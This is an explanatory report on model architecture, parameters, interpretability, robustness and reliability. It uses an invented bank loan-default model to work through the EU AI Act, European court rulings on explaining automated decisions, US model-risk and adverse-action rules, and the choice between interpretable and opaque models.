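# Model architecture, parameters and interpretability as requirements for robust and reliable AI systems

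## What architecture, parameters and interpretability are, and what robust and reliable mean

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output using numbers, called parameters, that a computer has fitted to past examples. Banks use such models to judge loan applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and chatbots run on very large ones. How a developer builds and runs a model affects how it behaves when the inputs change, when someone tries to fool it, and when someone asks it the same question twice. Where the output decides something important about a person, the developer often has to justify those choices in writing, and someone else must be able to check the justification. Interpretability methods, which help people understand what a model computes, are part of that check.

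In this invented example, a bank wants to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will default (stop repaying) within a year. Its model receives three facts about each applicant: the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments divided by monthly income), the number of payments missed in the past two years, and the time in the current job. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated probability is above 20%. One applicant, Keller, spends 40% of her income on debt payments, has missed one payment and has held her job for five years.

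### Structure, numbers and settings

The bank could use a small neural network with three inputs, a middle layer of four units and one output. Each middle unit multiplies the three inputs by three weights, adds a constant, and passes the result on if it is positive and zero if it is not. The output unit does a similar sum over the four results and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1, which the bank reads as the probability of default:

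$$h = \max(0,\, Wx + b), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v \cdot h + c)}}$$

Here $x$ holds the applicant's three values, $W$ holds twelve weights, $b$ four constants, $v$ four more weights, and $c$ is a single constant.

The *architecture* is the network's layout, with one middle layer, every input connected to every unit, and the cut at zero. The *parameters* are the 21 numbers in $W$, $b$, $v$ and $c$, which are set during training. The computer starts from random values. It then compares the network's estimates with the outcomes of past loans and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many times. *Hyperparameters* are the values the developer fixes before training, such as the number of units (four here) or the learning rate, which controls how far each step shifts the numbers. The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence,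 makes a similar distinction. Under the definitions reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training data serve to fit a system's "learnable parameters", validation data serve to tune its "non-learnable parameters", and testing data serve to evaluate the system independently before it goes on the market.

The same terms apply to a language model, which is a network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a transformer, a stack of layers in which an operation called attention lets the calculation for each token draw on earlier tokens. In three of every four layers, attention covers only a window of 4,096 tokens, which keeps the computation needed to run the model manageable; the last layer always covers the whole text. The version with seven billion parameters has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads (attention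 calculations that run side by side), and represents each token with 4,096 numbers, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). This version has more than 300 million times as many parameters as the bank's network.

Authors differ on where architecture ends and hyperparameters begin. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) lists the number of layers and their width under "Architecture" in a table of "pretraining hyperparameters", and lists the learning rate under a separate heading for optimisation. A parameter count gives little information about a model's shape. In the same table, the model with 360 million parameters has 32 layers, while the one with 1.7 billion has 24, each more than twice as wide.

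*Inference settings* are the choices made when running a trained model. The best known for language models is temperature, which controls how readily the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At zero, it always picks the most probable token. Software manuals often call temperature a "parameter", although training doesn't set it. Other inference settings include numerical precision (how many bits the computer keeps for each number) and batch size (how many requests it processes together).

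Even at temperature zero, the same prompt often gives different text on different runs because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, while 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010. The software chooses its order of addition partly by the shape of the batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a prompt processed with others can therefore get slightly different scores from the same prompt processed alone. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an argument by He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab that the calculation is usually deterministic for a given batch, and that users notice variation because the server batches their request with different ones each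 time. In the experiments of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), using 32-bit numbers largely removed the effect, whereas spreading the work over more graphics processors may have made it worse. For the bank's small network, the same rounding would change only the last decimals of an estimate, which would matter only to an applicant almost exactly at 20%.

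### Ways of understanding a model

A person who reads the network's 21 parameters learns very little from them, because each weight's effect depends on which middle units happen to be at zero. The bank could use a plainer formula, a logistic regression with four parameters:

$$z = -4 + 5 \times \text{debt ratio} + 0.8 \times \text{missed payments} - 0.1 \times \text{years employed}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

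For Keller, $z$ is −1.7 and the estimate is about 15%, so she gets the loan. A second missed payment would raise $z$ to −0.9 and the estimate to about 29%, and the bank would refuse her. Anyone with a calculator can follow this. The model is an *interpretable model* because its own form explains the decision.

A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method applied after training, usually to a model too complicated to read. Feature attribution, the usual kind, assigns each input a share of the output. Suppose the network's estimate for Keller is 17%, against an average of 8% for all applicants. An attribution method might credit six of the nine extra points to the missed payment and four to her debts, and subtract one for her years in the job. The method's calculation is separate from the network's, so the two can disagree. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the explanation reflects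 what the model computes. It is hardly an issue for the logistic formula, which can be read directly.

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal representations and computations. They record the intermediate numbers, or activations, that the network produces for an input, form a hypothesis about what some pattern among them represents, then alter the pattern and check whether the output changes as they predicted. This requires *white-box access*, meaning access to the network's weights and activations as well as its inputs and outputs. Much of this work concerns language models, whose input is free text rather than a short list of named facts.

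Authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" in opposite ways. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, use interpretability for how a model functions internally and explainability for why it made a particular decision. McGrath and Jonker divide the terms in much the same way in *What is AI interpretability?*, an introductory page from IBM. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does the reverse in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, using explainability for "how" and interpretability for "why".

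Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in the Bank for International Settlements paper *Managing explanations*, found no commonly agreed definition of explainability among financial regulators either. US agencies define it by how a system uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD's principles concern whether the people affected can understand how an outcome came about, and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how far someone can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A table of attributions for all three inputs could satisfy the American definition but be useless to Keller. So a demand that a model be "explainable" is incomplete unless it specifies what must be explained and to whom.

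### Robustness: accidents and attacks

Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when inputs or conditions change. Some changes are accidents. If a clerk types 0.41 for Keller's debt ratio instead of 0.40, the formula's estimate rises from 15.4% to 16.1%, which is harmless. *Distribution shift* is a larger accident, in which the data the model receives in use differ from the data it was trained on. If the bank trained its model on salaried employees and then opened a website for freelancers, short periods of employment would no longer mean what they did for employees, and the estimates could be wrong for thousands of people at once, even with every figure entered correctly.

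*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. The researchers made tools fail on purpose, renamed and reordered data fields, and rephrased instructions without changing their meaning. Most models coped well with the broken tools and altered formats. The models differed far more in how well they handled paraphrases, which is surprising because replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan" looks like an easier test. The researchers caution that their faults and format changes cover only part of what agents meet in practice.

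An attack differs from an accident in that somebody is searching for the change that does the most damage. An *adversarial example* is an input altered on purpose, often slightly, so that the model errs. Imagine an applicant with Keller's debts and five years in his job, but two missed payments. The formula puts him at 29%. If he claims ten years in the job, it puts him at 19.8% and the bank lends. With images the alteration can be too small for a person to see. A model that shrugs off random typing errors may still fail against someone who knows its weights, because random errors seldom point in the worst direction. (The Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a model can multiply a change in its input, limits the damage from both.)

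In *adversarial training*, the developer repeatedly searches for changes to the training inputs that push the model towards a wrong answer, and trains the model on the changed inputs paired with the right answers. This makes the model harder to fool with changes of that kind and size, but not necessarily with others.

Evidence that a system is robust to accidents does not show that it is robust to attacks, and published results often cover only one of the two. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out attacks. NIST defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances", but it lists adversarial examples separately, among security concerns. It also warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict, so a developer who improves one should measure the other again.

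### Reliability

Reliability is how consistently a system performs as specified over time, across repeated runs and across versions. The international standard that NIST quotes defines it as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions". Robustness, by contrast, concerns performance under other conditions. A credit model that worked without failure for a bank through ten calm years could fail in the first recession, which would make it reliable under the specified conditions but not robust to a downturn. A system can also be robust without being reliable. A language model might keep the same average accuracy however people phrase their questions, but give one person different answers to the same question on two days.

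Language models have made repeatability difficult to achieve. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, each task five times. They scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, because the score does not measure correctness. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, do not let users do this, so some of those models' variation may come from ordinary sampling.

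*Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities a model assigns and how often the predicted outcomes occur. If the bank's model gives 1,000 applicants an estimate of 15%, about 150 of them should default. If 300 do, the bank has taken on twice the risk it expected. Ranking and calibration are separate abilities, so the same model could still rank applicants perfectly from safest to riskiest. Rabanser and colleagues also found this difference in agents. Recent models' confidence estimates were better calibrated than those of earlier models, but no better at distinguishing successes from failures on the general-assistant tasks.

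Stability across versions also matters. Suppose the bank retrains its model every January, and Keller's estimate rises from 15% to 22% though nothing in her record has changed. She would lose her loan, yet the two versions may have the same overall accuracy, in which case a report that gives only the average would show no difference.

Some authors, including Rabanser and colleagues, count robustness as part of reliability. They average robustness, consistency and predictability (measured partly by calibration) into an overall reliability score, and report safety separately. By that score, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, much less than accuracy did. The result comes from two benchmarks, each run with one software set-up. It is enough to show that a more capable model is not necessarily more reliable, but a single reliability score should be reported with a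 list of its components.

### Who needs to know what

In the AI Act's definitions on the European Commission page, a *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority for anything other than private, non-professional purposes. If the bank buys its credit model, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds its own model, it is both, because putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change either definition. Each role's legal duties are separate from what each party needs to understand.

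| Party | In the credit case | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The vendor, or the bank's own developers | Why this architecture and these settings; how the model did in tests; where it fails |
| Deployer | The bank and its loan officers | Which applicants the model suits; how far to trust an estimate; when to override it |
| Affected person | Keller | Which facts decided the outcome, and whether any of them is wrong |
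| Supervisor | The public authority that oversees the bank or the AI system | Whether the evidence supports the bank's claims about the model |
| Auditor | A reviewer independent of the developers | Enough to repeat the tests: data, versions, settings and sometimes the weights |

No single explanation will suit everyone in that table. According to international guidance for insurers, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, auditors and supervisors are likely to need fuller technical information than policyholders. Surely they also need more than borrowers do.

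The loan officer has to act on an explanation that she usually cannot test. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research by Han and others (2023) in which laypeople's trust in an explanation depended on how faithful it was to the model, while experts trusted explanations that matched their existing beliefs. An experienced officer may therefore accept a wrong explanation of the bank's network because it sounds like good lending practice.

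## Finding out what has to be shown

Before the bank tests anything, it has to work out what the tests must show, starting from the legal texts. A duty to "achieve an appropriate level" of robustness is too vague to test as it stands. To turn it into a claim that could be false, the developer has to determine who owes the duty and to whom, whether it concerns the model or the whole system, and what result would count as failing. For the bank's credit formula, one such claim might be that if a clerk mistypes a debt ratio by one percentage point, at most one decision in a hundred changes. A developer can check this in an afternoon by altering past applications and counting how many decisions change. But the bank chose the figure of one in a hundred itself and will have to defend it.

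### Articles 15, 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act applies most of its technical requirements to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and Annex I lists laws on products that may contain AI, such as medical devices.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently in all three throughout its lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and it must withstand attempts by outsiders to change its outputs. Where appropriate, its defences must cover poisoned training data, tampered components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Providers of systems that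 keep learning in use must also control feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later inputs. A credit model that updated itself on repayment records would risk such a loop, because it would learn only about people the bank had already chosen to lend to.

Article 13 covers what the provider must tell the deployer, and does not entitle Keller to anything. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's purpose, the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity found in testing, and the foreseeable circumstances that could change those levels. They must also, "where applicable", describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and give information that helps the deployer interpret that output.

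Article 86 gives her the right to ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision, but it need not describe how the model works. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

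The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus that amended the Act in July, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 15. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. Credit assessment has the earlier date, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms. Lawmakers said they postponed the sections because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

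Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so it still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date. Its effect before December 2027 is doubtful, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed. A bank that refuses people today would be unwise to rely much on that argument. Systems put into service before 2 December 2027 will come under the Act's high-risk rules only after a significant change in their design. For the bank's model, refitting the same formula every January might not count as such a change, but replacing it with a neural network very probably would.

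### What "robustness" covers, and how much is enough

The Act deals with accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches the fourth paragraph of Article 15, on errors and faults, with what researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and the fifth, on cybersecurity, with adversarial robustness. On this reading, both paragraphs require resilience against disruptions to performance. A developer who reports only adversarial training as evidence of robustness has therefore addressed the fifth paragraph but not the fourth.

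Nolte and colleagues also find shortcomings in the provisions, which would make testing difficult. Article 15 gives no measure of an appropriate level, and it requires consistent performance without specifying how much variation is tolerable. Its duties apply to AI systems, but most robustness tests in the research literature test models. The credit formula, for example, is one part of a system that also includes a web form, a database and a loan officer, any of which could fail even if the formula worked perfectly. For a language model, consistency would plausibly include giving the same answer on repeated runs, which the formula does automatically.

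*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) also finds both the definition of robustness and the related provisions insufficiently specified, and doubts how much detail the coming standards will add. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which contains a compliance checklist for language models in hiring, leaves the provider to work out which numerical threshold corresponds to the appropriate level. Suitable tests are easier to find, though a provider who runs them may still not know whether the results are good enough. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists stress tests with extreme loads or edge cases, checks for drift in the incoming data, and deliberate fault injection in production-like conditions.

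For accuracy, at least, there is a proposal. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, suggests that a system should do at least as well as the average human at the task, or as well as the usual non-AI system if that beats the human. Other AI systems would join the comparison once their accuracy had been established for a reasonable time. The bank would then compare its network with its old scorecard. That is a sensible minimum, but it has no legal force, and it is harder to apply to lending than it looks, since the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. (The think tank that published the paper lists Amazon and Microsoft among the project's supporters, and states that its research is independent.)

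### The standards are late

European lawmakers meant the missing detail to come from harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for the AI Act. In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies announced that, as an exceptional measure, a draft can skip the final formal vote if it gets a positive result at the enquiry stage, when national members vote and comment. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, so the first editions may appear with known objections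 unanswered.

By July 2026 the committee had published EN 18286, on quality management, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, was still in development ("pr" marks a draft), as were the standards on risk management and cybersecurity. None of the major drafts on the sheet has "robustness" in its title. The cybersecurity draft matters for adversarial examples because the Act covers them under cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for that draft, *prEN 18282*, says it went to enquiry in May 2026 and lists publication for January 2027. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each standard after publication, then decides whether its reference can go into the Official Journal.

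International standards are further along. According to the Luxembourg sheet, the ISO/IEC 24029 series on assessing the robustness of neural networks and ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 on explainability have been published. The latter, a technical specification, describes what different people want from an explanation and the available approaches. The bank can use its vocabulary and methods, but following the specification does not give the bank the legal presumption. For now, the bank has to set its own thresholds and write down why it chose them.

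### What a refused applicant can ask for

EU data-protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and a ruling from February 2025 clarified what that explanation must contain. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the firm had reached its result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, showed her to be a very good risk, which didn't fit the operator's refusal. An Austrian court asked how much the firm had to disclose. The court's expert wanted the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to CK for each factor, and a list of other people's scores to compare with hers.

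In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the claimant could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

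Suppose Keller misses a second payment, applies again, and the bank refuses her on an estimate of 29%. The bank could tell her that it would have lent to her if she had missed only one payment. It could also tell her that, even with two missed payments, it would have lent to her if her debts had taken 30% of her income rather than 40%, because the estimate would then have been 19.8%. Both statements are true, but only the second describes something she can change soon. The judgment leaves the choice between them open.

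The word "actually" matters for opaque models. If a post-hoc method attributes the decision to Keller's debts when the network's output depended on her missed payments, the bank has not explained the procedure it applied, however clear its letter is. The faithfulness of an explanation is therefore a legal concern here as well as a technical one.

A company can't refuse simply by citing trade secrecy. It must give the information it considers protected to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. A bank that buys its model should make sure its contract with the vendor allows this disclosure. The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but a refusal may still qualify even if a loan officer signs it. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the same court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when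 the lender relies heavily on it.

### American banks

In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Fed issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the change, also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

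SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but expect banks to apply their own risk management to such tools. The guidance would cover the bank's formula and its small network, but not a language model that summarised applicants' bank statements, so the component whose behaviour is hardest to predict would have the least guidance. The OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

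Only the passage on conceptual soundness concerns interpretability. A validator checks whether the model's design makes sense for its purpose, which means examining and documenting the main modelling choices, the assumptions, the selection of data and the developer's tests. The agencies suggest that evaluating the theory behind the construction may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. They don't define interpretability measures. Under this wording, a validator of the bank's network could either calculate feature attributions or compare the network's estimates with the formula's and investigate the applicants whose estimates differ.

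The rule on refusals is binding and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Stating that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must relate to factors the system actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out any principal reason.

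Under the same commentary, a lender can pick the reasons by comparing the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just qualified or with all applicants, or by another method that gives substantially similar results. Suppose people who just qualify at the bank have, on average, debts of 45% of income, 0.8 missed payments and four years in the job. Keller, now refused, does worse than they do only on missed payments, so the letter gives one reason. Suppose the averages for all applicants are 30%, 0.4 and six years. Compared with these, her missed payments add 1.28 to her $z$, her debts add 0.5 and her time in the job adds 0.1, so the letter would probably mention her debts as well. Two accepted methods can therefore give her different reasons, even though anyone can read the formula.

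The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that a lender can't use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders against ticking the closest reason on the sample form when that wasn't the real one. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the current status of each circular before citing it. The claim in the bank's file should rest on the statute and Regulation B, which don't depend on the circulars.

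### Do these texts require a particular model or method?

None of the texts above bans "black boxes" or requires a named explanation technique, though people often claim otherwise. Article 15 of the AI Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways a provider may achieve robustness, but it doesn't mention any type of model. On Article 13, Schnurr argues that good information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limits can generally satisfy the interpretability requirement too. He leaves it to guidelines for each field to decide where a directly interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation is necessary. This is one scholar's reading, and the transparency standard could turn out stricter.

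Medical devices are an example outside lending. In guiding principles from June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts describe transparency as communicating appropriate information about a device to the people concerned, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends telling users about a device's inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations, and suggests a model card (a short standard summary) as one format. A manufacturer could follow these recommendations with a neural network that nobody can interpret.

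The claim is partly true, because the duties are much harder to meet with some models than with others. A lender that can't establish which factors led its network to refuse someone can't write a lawful American refusal letter, so it can't safely use that network for refusals. Under SR 26-2, more complex models carry more inherent risk, and riskier models call for more rigorous checks. The bank can read the reasons for a refusal off the weights of the four-parameter formula, but with the network it first has to show that its explanation method works.

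The table applies this to the credit case. The thresholds are invented. The American rows apply only if the bank lends in the United States. The evidence for the Article 13 and 15 rows would go into the technical documentation that Annex IV of the Act describes.

| Duty | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Article 15) | The model predicts defaults at least as well as the old scorecard, and about 15% of applicants with an estimate of 15% default | Results on later loans that the developers did not use in training |
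| Robustness (Article 15) | A one-point typing error in the debt ratio changes at most 1 decision in 100, and the estimates hold for freelancers | Altered copies of past applications; separate results for freelancers; monitoring for drift |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Nobody can turn a refusal into a loan by overstating time in the job | Attempts to do so with each self-reported fact; records of document checks |
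| Consistency (Article 15) | Retraining moves at most 1 in 100 unchanged applicants across the 20% line | Old and new versions run on the same applicants |
| Information for the deployer (Article 13) | Loan officers who have read the instructions recognise cases the model does not suit | The instructions; a trial with officers and sample cases |
| Explanation to the applicant (Article 86; data-protection law, C-203/22) | The letter describes the system's role, the data used and a change that would have reversed the result | The model rerun with the stated change, for a sample of refusals |
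| Specific reasons (Regulation B, US) | The reasons in each letter are the principal factors the model scored | Reasons recalculated from the model for a sample of letters; a record of the selection method |
| Conceptual soundness (SR 26-2, US; guidance only) | The design suits the purpose, and any extra complexity improves the estimates | Documented design choices; interpretability measures or a comparison with the simple formula |

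## Choosing between a directly interpretable model and an opaque one

The bank would have to verify explanations of an opaque model, so it needs to know how much accuracy it would gain from using the model.

### Candidates for tabular data

Credit data usually come as a table, with a row for each applicant and a column for each fact. The simplest candidate is logistic regression, the four-parameter formula that put Keller at 29% after her second missed payment. It multiplies each fact by a fixed weight, so it subtracts 0.1 for every year in a job, though the first year is surely more informative to a lender than the thirtieth.

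A *rule list* is a short series of if-then statements that the bank tries in order. One might read, "If the applicant has missed three or more payments, refuse; otherwise, if debts take over 45% of income and the job is under a year old, refuse; otherwise, lend." The reason for a refusal is the rule that applied. The drawback is that nearly identical applicants can get opposite answers, such as when debts take 44.9% of one applicant's income and 45.1% of another's.

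A *generalised additive model* (GAM) gives each input variable its own curve and adds up the results. The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed, is a GAM that builds its curves from many small decision trees.

*Boosted trees* are also sums of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, but each tree can combine several facts. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are common packages for building them. Nobody can read a thousand such trees, although a developer can require that the estimate only rise, or only fall, as the values of some facts increase. Neural networks are opaque even with only 21 parameters.

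*Tabular foundation models* are the newest candidates. The developer first trains a large network on a huge number of tables, many of them synthetic. The bank then gives the network its past loans, their outcomes and Keller's row, and gets back a probability without training anything. That probability depends on the network's weights and all the past loans, so the bank has no formula to print.

### A score that a person can check

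An additive model has the form

$$g(E[y]) = b + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

where $E[y]$ is the expected outcome (here the probability of default $p$), $b$ is a constant called the intercept, and $f_j$ is the curve for fact $x_j$. The function $g$ converts the probability to a scale on which adding makes sense. For a yes-or-no outcome it is usually the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is zero at 50% and negative below that. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

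To fit an EBM, the software starts with flat curves and sets the intercept from the average default rate. It fits a tiny tree to the current errors using only the debt ratio (perhaps with one split, at 35% of income), and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the debt curve. It does the same for missed payments and then for time in the job, each time using the errors that remain, and repeats the cycle thousands of times. Each tree uses only one fact, so all the debt trees add up to one graph. If people with high debts also miss payments, alternating in small steps divides the effect between the two curves instead of giving it all to whichever was fitted first.

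Suppose the bank fits an EBM and runs Keller through it after her second missed payment.

| Term | Keller's value | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | −2.0 |
| Debt ratio | 40% | +0.9 |
| Missed payments | 2 | +1.1 |
| Time in job | 5 years | −0.4 |
| Sum | | −0.4 |

The probability is $1/(1+e^{0.4})$, or about 40%, so the bank refuses her. The software shifts each curve to average zero over the training data, so each term compares Keller with the average past borrower. The intercept alone corresponds to a probability of about 12%. Her missed payments raised the estimate most, followed by her debts. Her five years in the job lowered it, so they can't be a reason for refusal. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* calls such explanations exact in a 2025 description of the EBM, because they are the terms of the calculation itself. The bank needs no separate attribution method, such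 as Shapley values.

In the United States, Regulation B's commentary lets a lender compare a refused applicant with all applicants, but the training data contain only people the bank lent to. The bank should probably recentre the curves on all applicants before it ranks the reasons for refusal.

The bank can also work out what would have changed its decision. The 20% limit corresponds to log-odds of about −1.39. If the missed-payments curve is at zero for one missed payment, then one fewer missed payment would bring Keller's sum to −1.5, or 18%, and she would get the loan. If the debt curve is at zero when debts take 30% of income, cutting her debts to that level would bring her sum to −1.3, or 21%, and the bank would still refuse her.

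### Forcing a direction

A *monotonic constraint* lets the developer require that the estimate never falls when, say, missed payments rise and everything else stays the same. Boosted-tree software enforces this as it builds each tree. It rejects any split that would put a lower value on the side with more missed payments, and it prevents splits further down the tree from reversing that order. Since no tree's output falls as missed payments rise, their sum doesn't either. The guarantee therefore covers every applicant, including those with combinations of facts that nobody has tested.

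The guarantee is still narrow. The estimate may stay flat where it ought to rise, and the trees remain unreadable. The guarantee also applies only when everything else stays the same. If the table has another column for months since the last missed payment, a new missed payment changes both columns, and the estimate could fall unless the developer constrains both. The constraint also does not stop an applicant from overstating his time in the job, because this moves the estimate in the direction the constraint allows.

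A constraint reduces accuracy when the assumed direction is wrong. Suppose 9% of applicants with no debts default, perhaps because many have never borrowed before, against 5% of those whose debts take 10% of income. If the model's predicted risk can't fall as debts rise, it can't match this pattern. If the groups are equally large and the model has no other facts to separate them, its best estimate is 7% for both, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. The bank could add a column that marks people who have never borrowed. When the assumed direction is right, the constraint reduces accuracy very little and can even improve it, because it stops the software from fitting dips that are only noise. Ramachandram and colleagues suggest monotonic constraints or rule-based models for financial risk scoring. An EBM can also have constraints, which give the bank the guarantee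 as well as the curves.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models from the start rather than explain black boxes afterwards, which she thinks will perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. Her argument depends on whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour. If a simple explanation agreed with a bank's opaque model for every applicant, the bank could use the explanation instead of the model. If it disagrees for some applicants, they get false reasons, and the bank may not know who they are.

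*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) places the burden of proof on those who choose an opaque model. It expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build an interpretable alternative. It also counts proprietary models as black boxes, so a vendor's secret logistic formula qualifies just as a neural network does.

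The faithfulness argument is strongest against explanations that stand in for the whole model. It is much weaker against a statement such as "with one missed payment you would have got the loan", because the bank can check it by changing that one input and rerunning the model. This check works with a model of any complexity, and the EU's Court of Justice has accepted that such a statement can be enough. But the statement doesn't give the bank the list of principal reasons that American law requires.

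Another reply is that wrong decisions hurt people too. Ramachandram and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that errs in 2% of cases and explains nothing, and a physician who errs in 15% but can explain every decision. They expect most stakeholders to hesitate to trust the tool. They may be right, but a gap that large would give a patient good reason to choose the tool anyway. The example applies to lending only if opaque credit models have a similar advantage in accuracy, and the measured gaps are far smaller.

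Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), comes close to Rudin's position on credit. *Task 3* of its guidance on explaining AI decisions states that the standards of justification for loan decisions "largely dictate" transparent systems. It accepts black boxes for images and speech, where interpretable models may not be feasible. It also describes a compromise in banking and insurance. Some firms train an opaque "challenger" model on the same data as their interpretable model and use it to find useful features or check the interpretable model's performance, but they keep the interpretable model for decisions about customers. If the challenger's results influence those decisions, the ICO expects the firm to document and explain the challenger to the same standard.

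### How much accuracy is at stake

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested only interpretable methods, on 216 datasets. EBMs performed best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, they had a slight advantage, but most other methods were hard to tell apart, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which method would perform best.

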